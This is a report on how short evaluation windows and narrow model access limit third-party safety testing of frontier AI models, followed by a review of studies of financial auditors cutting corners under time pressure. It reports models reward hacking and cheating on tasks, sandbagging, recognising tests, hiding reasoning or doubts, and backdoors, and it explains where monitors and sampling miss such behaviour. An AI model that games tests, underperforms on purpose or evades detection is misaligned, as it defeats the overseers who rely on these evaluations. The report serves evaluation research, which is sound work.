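# How time pressure and limited access affect third-party AI evaluations

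## What third-party AI evaluators do and what they need

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing of an AI model, or the checking of its developer's safety claims, by an organisation outside the company that built it. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, AI research that accelerates beyond human control, and models that deceive the people who run them. Developers use the results to help decide whether and how to release a model, and often summarise them in the system card, the technical and safety document published with the model. Because evaluators usually work before release, they depend on the developer for nearly everything, including when they first get to use the model, how much of it they can see, and often what they may publish.

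### Who the evaluators are and who asks for their work

The field of third-party AI evaluation is small and varied. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Donations provide most of its funding, and it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free model access. Apollo Research looks for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. SecureBio works on biological risk and built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on laboratory virology. Two government bodies do similar work: the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The AI Verification and Evaluation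 Research Institute (AVERI) studies how audits of AI developers should run but does not do the testing itself.

Developers usually request third-party evaluations. Of the fifteen model evaluation reports that METR lists between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve came from partnerships with the developer. The other three cover Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, whose weights anyone could download. Before a closed model is released, only the developer can give outsiders access to it.

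Developers ask evaluators for different kinds of work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways the company uses outside assessors. In independent evaluations, outside teams apply their own methods to a question such as how well a model can plan laboratory work. In methodology reviews, they check the company's methods and evidence without repeating the tests. OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss, its open-weight release, because the key experiment was to retrain the model to be as dangerous as possible, and few outsiders have the infrastructure for that. The reviewers spent several weeks on the material, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response. In expert probing, specialists use the model themselves. For GPT-5, a panel tested its own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model, a version that answers every request, and scored how much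 the answers would help a novice.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage, working for the company from an unredacted copy of its report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says developers bring in outside evaluators to confirm their own tests, check whether the conclusions hold under different methods, and add expertise. Its members see this work as supplementing internal testing, not replacing it.

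### One evaluation from contract to publication

METR published a dated log showing the stages of its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. The process began with a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication. METR (2026) explained in a post on confidentiality that only the METR researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and that they refer to it by codename.

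METR first got access on November 4, to an early checkpoint, a version saved partway through the model's development. On November 5 METR sent OpenAI a list of questions and gained access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before an answer. This access came without a guarantee that OpenAI would store none of the traffic. Evaluators want that guarantee because tests stored in a developer's logs may leak into later training. METR received a newer checkpoint on November 7, and on November 11 OpenAI told METR to treat it as final. The next day OpenAI reported that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent a preliminary report for review on November 14.

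Most of the tests already existed. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes even more preparation, with staff designing and approving the experiments and drafting the report of results before they connect to the model. But evaluators can make some changes only once they have access. METR's scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it, used more text per action than usual because OpenAI's interface lacked a setting the scaffold relied on. METR therefore raised the allowance to 32 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per attempt, its highest ever.

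METR then worked on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. It tried two other scaffolds, including OpenAI's own. Both seemed to do worse than METR's, but METR could not run them on the same set of tasks and never completed a like-for-like comparison.

The main runs covered 170 software and research tasks, each with an estimate of how long it takes a skilled person. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, by fitting a logistic curve to its success rate against task length. The estimate for this model was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

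METR then had to find out how much of that figure was an artefact. Its staff reviewed failed attempts and found seven tasks that were broken or ambiguous. Excluding them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. An AI monitor also searched 385 runs for reward hacking, where a model gets the score by cheating instead of doing the task. It flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures had already lowered the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes. The monitor and staff also checked 81 transcripts with visible reasoning for signs that the model was hiding its abilities. The monitor raised seven alarms, all false.

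METR concluded that the model was a low-risk incremental improvement, based partly on claims it could not test. For instance, OpenAI had assured METR that no training had directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results. METR accepted these statements as true without verifying them, and said so. It published the report on November 19, after OpenAI had reviewed it.

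The bug notice came two days before the draft was due. When time is that short, evaluators still have to sign the contract, run the prepared tests and write the report, so they first cut back on adapting tests, elicitation, debugging, repeat runs and reading transcripts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that with about three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build scaffolds for the particular model or re-run failed tests. This is a judgment based on published reports and the literature, not a measurement, but METR's log is consistent with it. METR did not finish its scaffold comparison, and it read only a limited sample of the reasoning, though it hoped to cover all its main runs in future.

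In 2024, AISI planned a few days for automated tests, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. It allowed one to two weeks of testing for manual elicitation and some expert probing. It allowed several weeks for full expert red-teaming (sustained attempts to draw out harmful behaviour), and the same for studies of whether people perform a task better with the model than without it. An evaluator with a week can therefore run the automated tests, but AISI warned against drawing strong claims from those alone.

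### Time, access and freedom to publish

Time is the most visible shortage. METR had ten business days of access to each of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026), half of what the European Union's code of practice treats as adequate for most evaluations. Giving evaluators more time can delay the release. If they start earlier instead, the developer may keep changing the model, and their findings will then be about a version nobody will use.

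Evaluators can also have limited access to the model. There are three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, but cannot see the model's internals. For example, they can ask a helpful-only model for dangerous instructions and judge what it knows when it does not refuse. Black-box access can be fairly extensive. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, all through an ordinary API.

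Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as output probabilities or some activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs), or the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further) through an interface. With output probabilities, an evaluator can use a single query to find how often a model would pick a one-in-a-thousand answer to a multiple-choice question, instead of the thousands of samples needed with black-box access.

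White-box access gives an evaluator full access to a model's internals, including activations and gradients (which show how the output would shift if an internal value changed), and the freedom to retrain the model. An evaluator could build a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Developers have reason to be cautious, because deeper access makes the model easier to steal or reconstruct.

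Besides access to the model, evaluators have come to rely heavily on non-public information about it. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR treated these, along with its knowledge of earlier models and trends, as its primary evidence and its own tests as a supplement. Charnock and colleagues group the useful information into training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's internal test results and its safeguards. They think good information can partly make up for a short evaluation period, because it helps evaluators understand their results sooner. But if the period is very short, evaluators have no time to read the extra documents. Even a full description of the training data is a poor way to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), which an evaluator could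 detect far more easily with access to the model's internals.

The Frontier Model Forum's members hold that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". This rule is a problem because someone has to decide what is necessary, and only the developer knows what information assessors could ask for.

The remaining shortage is freedom to publish: OpenAI, for one, reviews and approves what its assessors publish about unreleased models.

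### What counts as a reliable finding

In this report, an evaluation is reliable if it yields few false negatives and few false positives, and if the evaluators conclude no more than the tests support. A false negative misses a capability or behaviour the model has, often because of weak elicitation. A false positive overstates the danger. This can happen when an evaluator counts a task the model cheated on as a real success, or tunes the scaffold on the same tasks used for scoring, which is why AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring. A false negative can put a dangerous model on the market with too few safeguards, while a false positive may hold back a harmless one. Extra time reduces both errors because evaluators can repeat tests and investigate odd results.

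False negatives are more likely when a model deliberately underperforms on a test (sandbagging) or recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise a METR task.

Evaluators also need more evidence to rule out a capability than to show that a model has it. One clean success is enough to show a capability, but a model may fail because the prompt was poor, the task was broken, or it underperformed deliberately. To rule a capability out, an evaluator needs tasks hard enough that the model scores below the maximum, elicitation about as good as a determined user would manage, and some reason to believe that the model did not underperform deliberately. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence as a common flaw in safety arguments.

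In November 2025, METR could still make a fair case that its tasks were hard enough to measure models more capable than the one it was testing. A hypothetical composite agent that matched the best result any model had achieved on each task had a time horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for the model under test. By June 2026, the tasks were no longer hard enough. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still judged the model likely unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied on the general trend and a little information from Anthropic for this judgment.

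Later that month, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the result depended on how METR scored the cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheated runs counted as failures, over 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours if they were excluded, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR declined to call any of these a robust measurement. It concluded from OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

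Both jobs appear in the summary that METR (2026) published in November on Claude Mythos 5.2. METR said outright that it believed the model was a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It said only that it was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought this unlikely.

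## How short windows and narrow access cause missed findings

Ruling out a rare behaviour takes many runs. Suppose a model does something dangerous, such as switching off a monitor, in a fraction p of its runs. An evaluator who makes n independent runs has a (1 − p)^n chance of never seeing it. If p is 1 in 1,000, an evaluator who makes 100 runs will miss the behaviour about 90% of the time.

An evaluator who has seen nothing in n runs can also work out how high the rate, p, might still be. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety staff use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies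 to subgroups, such as one age group. If an AI evaluator has 840 clean runs spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each kind has only 84 runs and an upper bound of 3.6%.

### How many runs fit in a window

Suppose an evaluator is looking for a behaviour that occurs in 1 run in 1,000. Each run of the agent task takes 8 hours and the rate limit allows 10 runs at once, so the evaluator can complete at most 30 runs a day.

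| Window | Runs at once | Total runs | Chance of missing the behaviour | Upper bound if all runs are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 10 | 210 | 81% | 1 in 70 |
| 7 days | 20 | 420 | 66% | 1 in 140 |
| 28 days (20 business days) | 10 | 840 | 43% | 1 in 280 |
| 28 days (20 business days) | 20 | 1,680 | 19% | 1 in 560 |

For sampling alone, doubling the rate limit helps as much as doubling the window. The evaluator needs about 3,000 runs to reduce the chance of a miss to 5%, which takes 100 days with 10 runs at once or a week with 143. A late change of model makes a miss more likely because it leaves time for fewer runs. In November 2025, METR received a bug notice two days before the deadline. An evaluator who had to start again at that point would manage 60 runs with 10 at once and miss the behaviour 94% of the time.

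Chat replies are far easier to sample than long agent runs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 public conversations in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* At that size, a behaviour with a true rate of 3 in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Even a developer replaying its own traffic can draw only so many samples, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

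Small samples can make a model look much safer than it is. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. Two of the models also swapped places in the safety ranking once there were 1,000 replies per request.

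These calculations assume that the runs are independent, and often they aren't. Evaluators repeat tasks, and a model that misbehaves on one attempt at a task is more likely to misbehave on the next. In the extreme case, the model misbehaves every time on one task in 1,000 and never on the others. An evaluator who makes ten attempts at each of 84 tasks then has 84 independent observations rather than 840, and the chance of a miss is 92% instead of 43%. Most real cases probably lie in between. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for related test items. An evaluator looking for rare behaviour therefore gains more from new tasks than from repeats, but new tasks take time to write.

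The formula also assumes that the evaluator notices the behaviour whenever it happens. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a trial records no harms, reviewers check how thorough its detection methods were. If an AI evaluator's checks catch only half of the cases, the chance of a miss over 840 runs rises from 43% to 66%. An evaluator without access to the chain of thought has this problem with any behaviour that shows mainly in the model's reasoning.

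### How much measured ability rises with effort

A capability score depends on the prompts, tools and computation that the evaluator gave the model. Once the evaluator removes successes that came from cheating, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and it usually rises as the evaluator does more work.

The best recent evidence that limited computation causes evaluators to miss capabilities comes from *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual on private hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60,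 but the total adds up because evaluators need to run many tasks several times each.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased frontier models' estimated time horizon on hacking tasks (the length of task, in human working time, that they complete 80% of the time) from about 2 hours to about 14. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Larger budgets helped newer models more, so an old budget becomes less adequate with each release.

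Extra computation helps much less on some tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones:

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points, except HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
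| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on the test's own scale |

Models differed widely on the first two tests, which the averages don't show. The gains on the software tests were small partly because the budgets were already large, and all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when the budget ran out. HealthBench is a better example of a real plateau under this set-up, since every model levelled off within the small typical budget.

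A flat curve can also mean that the agent is using its budget badly. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared an offensive hacking test, Cybench, with a defensive one, BOTS v1, in which agents investigate security logs. On Cybench, a larger budget let agents explore for longer and gave them more chances to recover from mistakes. On BOTS v1, agents often used the extra budget to keep searching after they had missed the key evidence, and scores barely changed. Better tools or prompts might still have raised those scores.

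An evaluator's tools can matter as much as the budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated network attacks when its scaffold used compaction, which condenses earlier work to help the model keep track of a long task. An evaluator whose scaffold lacks this feature would underestimate the model. The number of tries also matters. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit further answers within an attempt, the best score rose 6 to 17 percentage points above the first submission's, depending on the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained far more when they were told whether each answer was right. A hacker usually gets that feedback, because an exploit either works or doesn't, but someone following a model's advice on a slow laboratory procedure may not.

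Fine-tuning can raise scores further, though the public evidence comes mostly from small open models. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on synthetic hacking transcripts raised its single-attempt success rate on one set of challenges from 2.0% to 7.7%. Giving the original model a second attempt raised its success rate only to 3.0%. Evaluators can fine-tune a closed model only if its developer allows it.

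All of this takes time that could otherwise go to sampling. If a larger token budget doubles the length of each run from 8 hours to 16, then 28 days give 420 runs instead of 840, and the chance of missing the 1-in-1,000 behaviour goes back up to 66%. An evaluator with a short window has to choose between measuring the model's best performance and looking for rare behaviours.

### The steps that set a minimum time

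More money or a higher rate limit can shorten the runs' share of an evaluation, but some steps have to happen in order. A simple formula for the total time is

T = S + nh/r

where S is the time for steps that have to happen one after another, n is the number of runs, h is the hours per run and r is the number of runs at once. In the four-week example, nh/r is 28 days. Raising the limit from 10 runs at once to 100 cuts that to 2.8 days, but S stays the same.

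Debugging is one of these steps, because each fix depends on the result of the last test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, recommends in its *Best Practice* for third-party evaluators that they alternate small debugging runs with larger validation runs before starting the full evaluation. If a fault appears only at the end of an 8-hour task, five rounds of repair take at least 40 hours, regardless of the rate limit.

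Elicitation also happens in stages. The Network suggests exploring on two to five test items, tuning prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for final scoring, which the evaluator can't start until the tuning is finished.

Long agent runs are hard to divide. If an agent needs ten hours to finish a task, ten one-hour runs can't replace the full run. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones at the same total cost. Splitting the budget worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a code repository.

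Human trials have a similar limit. Recruiting more people makes the result more precise, but it doesn't shorten the time each person needs to do the task.

AI agents already reduce some of this work. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents on simulated conversations. A batch of 100 took under ten minutes, but most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulator to the bank's systems and keeping the two consistent. An evaluator can do much of that work before the window opens if the developer's interface doesn't change. Agents can also help build tools. According to OpenAI, AISI's testers used the company's coding agent, Codex, to build a custom scaffold that applied a jailbreak across many hacking requests to GPT-5.5.

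Reading transcripts is probably where agents save the most time. In November 2025, METR used a monitor so that its staff had to check only about a fourteenth of the runs for reward hacking. Staff rejected nearly half of the monitor's flags, so the human check was necessary. But it couldn't show how many cases the monitor had missed, so the Network recommends checking AI scanners against human labels on a representative sample. Human review can greatly change the result. OpenAI reports that in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, removing successes that people had identified as reward hacking cut the time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6.

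AI agents reduce the time needed to build tools, run evaluations and do a first reading of the results, and they will probably reduce it further as they improve. They save much less time on human trials, on validating the agents' own judgments, and on waiting for a developer to answer a question or fix a checkpoint.

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security recommends that evaluators who are short of time start with light tests and go deeper where those show a signal, as summarised in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This makes sense for common capabilities but works badly for rare behaviour. An evaluator who does twenty quick runs will miss a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs 98% of the time, and so will usually have no signal to follow.

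### When access can replace time

Some kinds of access reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs. Output probabilities are the clearest case.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted risks in samples much larger than the ones they tested. For each request, they calculated the probability p that the model would give a particular harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. They converted each p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest requests, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

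That is a large saving, but the method has two weaknesses for safety work. Across all settings tested, its forecasts of the worst case were too low 34% of the time. The probability that a model produces one exact sentence can also differ widely from the probability that it gives useful help, which it could word in many ways.

Angell and colleagues also used the model's activations. They added a vector to the activations that made harmful replies more common, then sampled from this altered model. To recover the original model's rate, they weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and averaged over all the replies:

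estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

Here k is the number of replies, h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and P and Q are the original and altered models. The results matched those of ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000.

A similar saving in the worked example would cut the number of runs from 3,000 to between 150 and 300, and the time from 100 days to between 5 and 10. That saving is still uncertain because the tests covered single replies from small open models, not agents working for hours. The ratio P/Q multiplies across every token the model writes, so over a long run it could become too unstable to use.

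Evaluators with only black-box access can sometimes reduce the number of runs they need by sampling efficiently. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long replies, using as few as 200 queries. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If 10% of prompts pass a first length threshold, 10% of those pass a second and 10% of those pass a third, the final rate is 1 in 1,000, and the evaluator can estimate it without waiting for a 1-in-1,000 event. This works because length has intermediate steps that can be measured, which may not be true of deception or sabotage. The prompts also came from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

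In other cases, extra time can't make up for missing access. Sheahan and Carroll compared their estimates with the true rates in OpenAI's traffic. Across all types of misalignment, the estimates were off by a factor of 3.6 on average when the AI judge could see the chain of thought, and 4.0 when it couldn't. That overall loss was modest, but for concealed uncertainty, where a model hides its doubts from the user, the error grew about threefold without the chain of thought. More samples wouldn't fix this, because the judge would still lack the evidence it needed.

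The choice of conversations also affects the accuracy of estimates. In tests by OpenAI, estimates from recent private traffic were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for behaviours tied to agent work, which the public data mostly lacks, than for other behaviours. An outside evaluator could sample the public data for a year and still have the wrong mix of conversations.

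Backdoors are the extreme case. If the trigger is one phrase of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion candidates, and random search would be impractical even with 200 business days instead of 20. This is one reason Charnock and colleagues conclude that time, information and model access aren't interchangeable.

They also point out that evaluators typically need more time to use deeper access. Angell and colleagues had to collect safe and unsafe examples, build the steering vector and use a tenth of the requests to search for good settings before making their main estimates. Fine-tuning requires training data, a training run and a new round of tests. In the formula for total time, deeper access can lower n but raises S. An evaluator who receives fine-tuning access on the fifth day of a seven-day window will probably have no time to use it.

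## Surveys and experiments on financial auditors under time pressure

The calculations so far assume an evaluator who works carefully until the last hour, but people who are short of time often take shortcuts. Researchers have studied this for almost fifty years among financial auditors, the accountants who check companies' accounts. Like AI evaluators, auditors often work to deadlines they didn't set and depend on evidence from the company they are checking. Their readers also can't see most of the work behind a report.

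### Two kinds of pressure and the shortcuts auditors take

*An Empirical Analysis Of The Effects Of Auditor Time Budget Pressure* (Margheim, Kelley and Pattison, 2005) distinguishes two kinds of time pressure. Time budget pressure comes from having too few allotted hours, for example because a client negotiated a lower fee and the audit firm cut the hours to match. Time deadline pressure comes from a fixed date by which the work must be finished. A client in merger talks, for example, might want its audited accounts several days early. Auditors can relieve budget pressure by working unpaid evenings and leaving those hours off the time sheet. Extra hours help less against a deadline, because some work has to wait for the client or for an earlier step.

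The best-studied shortcut is premature sign-off, in which an auditor marks a required step as done without completing it or replacing it with another. Auditors may also accept a weak explanation from the client, skim documents, test fewer items than planned, skip research into an accounting rule, or drop an awkward item instead of pursuing it.

Under-reporting hours is a different problem, because the audit itself may be complete and only the time record false. But Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues (2002) point out in *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-off in Western Europe* that planners use these false records to set the next budget, which is then too small again.

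### What auditors admit to

Rhode's 1978 survey of 1,526 American auditors began this line of research. Arnold and colleagues list 22 studies, in which the admitted rates of premature sign-off vary widely. In 1991, Raghunathan found that about 58% of 409 auditors had signed off prematurely at some point in their careers. In 1997, Reckers and colleagues found that 78% of the seniors they surveyed had done so at least once in the past year.

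McNair's 1991 survey of 150 staff accountants gives the fullest breakdown. The table counts everyone who said they did something either rarely or frequently, and shows the penalty firms enforced.

| Shortcut | Admitted it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Moving hours between tasks | 79.3% | None |
| Taking work home without charging for it | 67.3% | None |
| Under-reporting hours | 62.7% | None |
| Accepting a weak client explanation | 60.0% | Counselling |
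| Moving billable hours to office time | 54.0% | Counselling |
| Moving hours between clients | 48.0% | Counselling |
| Not researching a technical issue | 45.3% | Counselling |
| Not pursuing a questionable item | 43.3% | Counselling |
| Superficial review | 35.3% | Dismissal |
| Premature sign-off | 20.7% | Dismissal |

Auditors report the most heavily penalized acts least often. They may actually avoid these acts, or they may be less willing to admit to them, and a survey can't separate the two explanations.

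Arnold and colleagues suggest that the rise from 58% to 78% may mean the problem was getting worse. That is possible, since a question about a whole career should produce a higher rate than one about a single year. But Raghunathan surveyed auditors at all levels and Reckers surveyed only seniors, so the rise could also come from the difference in samples.

In *Auditor time budget pressure*, Otley and Pierce (1996) found that among 260 audit seniors in Ireland, shortcuts became much more frequent as budgets came to seem nearly unattainable. Soobaroyen and Chengabroyan (2006) found that premature sign-off first rose and then fell as budgets got tighter. Perhaps some auditors stop trying to meet a budget they see as hopeless.

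Auditors also cut corners for reasons other than time pressure. When Willett and Page asked 112 British auditors in 1996 why they might consider irregular methods, 60.5% cited budget pressure, 41.1% unimportant work and 30.3% boring work. *Incidence of "Premature Sign-off" on Audit Procedure*, a survey of Malaysian audit firms with 99 responses, linked premature sign-off to tight budgets, weak supervision and steps that seemed unnecessary.

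To reduce the incentive to lie, some researchers ask auditors what a colleague would do. Arnold and colleagues described an over-budget audit to 200 managers and partners in seven European countries. Each respondent divided 100% among seven things the auditor might do. On average, they gave 21.7% to finishing the task and reporting all the extra hours, 53.4% to finishing it but hiding some or all of the hours, and 24.9% to leaving it unfinished. A history of budget problems made respondents expect more hidden hours but didn't significantly change how often they expected unfinished work. These answers measure what respondents believe about others, and people tend to think others are less honest than themselves.

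The most recent large-firm evidence is less alarming. Nehme, Michael and Haslam (2022), in *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour*, surveyed 145 auditors at the UK's Big Four firms. They asked how far respondents agreed with statements about auditors in general, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree):

| Statement, in short | Average score |
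|---|---|
| On a tight budget, auditors do chargeable work in their own time | 2.01 |
| Senior and staff auditors knowingly under-report hours | 2.40 |
| Premature sign-off usually happens in low-risk areas | 2.58 |
| Auditors may accept weak explanations on a tight budget | 3.01 |
| Auditors sign off required steps early under budget pressure | 3.17 |
| Auditors tend not to pursue unexpected problems on a tight budget | 3.30 |
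| Cutting samples without noting it is common under tight deadlines | 3.67 |
| Auditors claim to have performed a control they skipped, to meet a deadline | 3.97 |

On average, respondents agreed that auditors work unrecorded hours, were neutral about premature sign-off, and mostly rejected the idea that auditors fake work. An average of 3.17 doesn't show how many auditors sign off early, and it could hide a split between respondents who agreed and those who disagreed. The researchers arranged visits to the firms to collect the answers, which may have made respondents more careful.

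Experienced auditors were more willing than trainees to say that auditors record controls they never performed (3.72 against 4.19 for tight budgets). Nehme and colleagues suggest that experienced auditors find such cases when they review juniors' work. Trainees, who do most of the fieldwork, also have more to lose by admitting the practice.

### Which kind of pressure leads to which shortcut

In *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure Versus Time Budget* (Kelly, Margheim and Pattison, 1999), senior auditors reported facing deadline pressure more often than budget pressure, and most found deadline pressure more stressful. Staff auditors, who are more junior, reported about equal amounts of both.

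Margheim and colleagues later varied the two pressures separately. They sent 460 auditors a description of a four-week audit of a small software company and received 135 replies. In some versions, the audit firm had cut the budgeted hours by about 20%. In others, merger talks had brought the due date forward, removing about 20% of the available time. Respondents estimated the probability that the auditors in the story would do each of several things at least once. The table gives the average estimates for the staff auditor.

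| What the staff auditor would do | Budget pressure: moderate → high | Deadline pressure: moderate → high |
|---|---|---|
| Under-report hours | 33% → 46%* | 37% → 42% |
| Sign off steps prematurely | 31% → 37% | 29% → 40%* |
| Review documents superficially | 35% → 51%* | 34% → 54%* |
| Do less work than is reasonable | 33% → 43%* | 31% → 46%* |
| Research accounting rules inadequately | 43% → 56%* | 45% → 55%* |
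| Accept a weak client explanation | 48% → 58% | 47% → 60%* |
| Make careless mistakes | 42% → 61%* | 43% → 61%* |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Only budget pressure significantly raised expected under-reporting of hours, which makes sense because under-reporting helps an auditor meet a budget but not a deadline. Budget and deadline pressure both raised the rates of most other shortcuts by 10 to 20 percentage points.

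For the senior auditor in the story, budget pressure significantly raised estimates for five of the six shortcuts, and deadline pressure for only two. The study was probably too small to show which shortcuts deadlines leave unaffected, since only 61 seniors answered these questions, with 13 to 19 reading each version of the story. For example, their estimate for premature sign-off rose from 29% to 42% under deadline pressure. This increase was not significant, although it was slightly larger than the significant one for staff auditors.

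In *Time budget pressure, auditors' personality type, and the incidence of reduced audit quality practices*, Gundry and Liyanarachchi (2007) gave New Zealand auditors several hypothetical audits. Budget pressure was linked to premature sign-off but not to accepting weak explanations, while personality type was linked to both. Margheim and colleagues, however, had earlier found that for audit seniors, budget pressure significantly increased the acceptance of weak explanations but not premature sign-off. The surveys therefore give stronger support to the claim that pressure increases shortcuts in general than to any claim about which kind of pressure causes which shortcut.

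Stress may explain part of the increase. Srimindarti, Hardiningsih and colleagues surveyed 62 auditors in Central Java and concluded that time budget pressure lowered audit quality by increasing stress (*Work stress, time budget pressure, and audit sustainable process and quality*, 2025). They used a convenience sample, and all the measures came from one questionnaire, so stressed auditors may have answered every question more negatively.

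Some experiments find no effect. In *Staff auditor reporting decisions under time deadline pressure*, 67 accounting students played staff auditors, and most reported a doubtful issue whether or not they were under deadline pressure. The result is a reason to doubt that pressure affects every decision, although students in an exercise don't have a client or a promotion to worry about.

### What auditors cut first

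Experiments that measure actual work avoid some of the problems with surveys. McDaniel (1990), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance*, varied how much time pressure auditors faced and whether they had a structured list of procedures. As pressure increased, auditors became more efficient but less effective, with or without the list.

According to *How Do Auditors Order Their Tasks* (Mocadlo, 2016), McDaniel's earlier dissertation found that having a structured programme affected how auditors cut their work. Auditors with one dropped some subtasks entirely and finished the rest, while those without one were more likely to do part of every subtask and finish none. A reviewer can spot a missing subtask more easily than several half-finished ones.

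Auditors short of time also tend to keep up the work that is easiest to count. In *The effect of time pressure on auditor attention to qualitative aspects of misstatements*, Braun (2000) had auditors look for errors in a company's accounts, which also contained signs of possible fraud. Under time pressure, they still recorded how often errors occurred but paid less attention to the kind of error. An auditor working this way could count every error and still miss that they all pointed to fraud.

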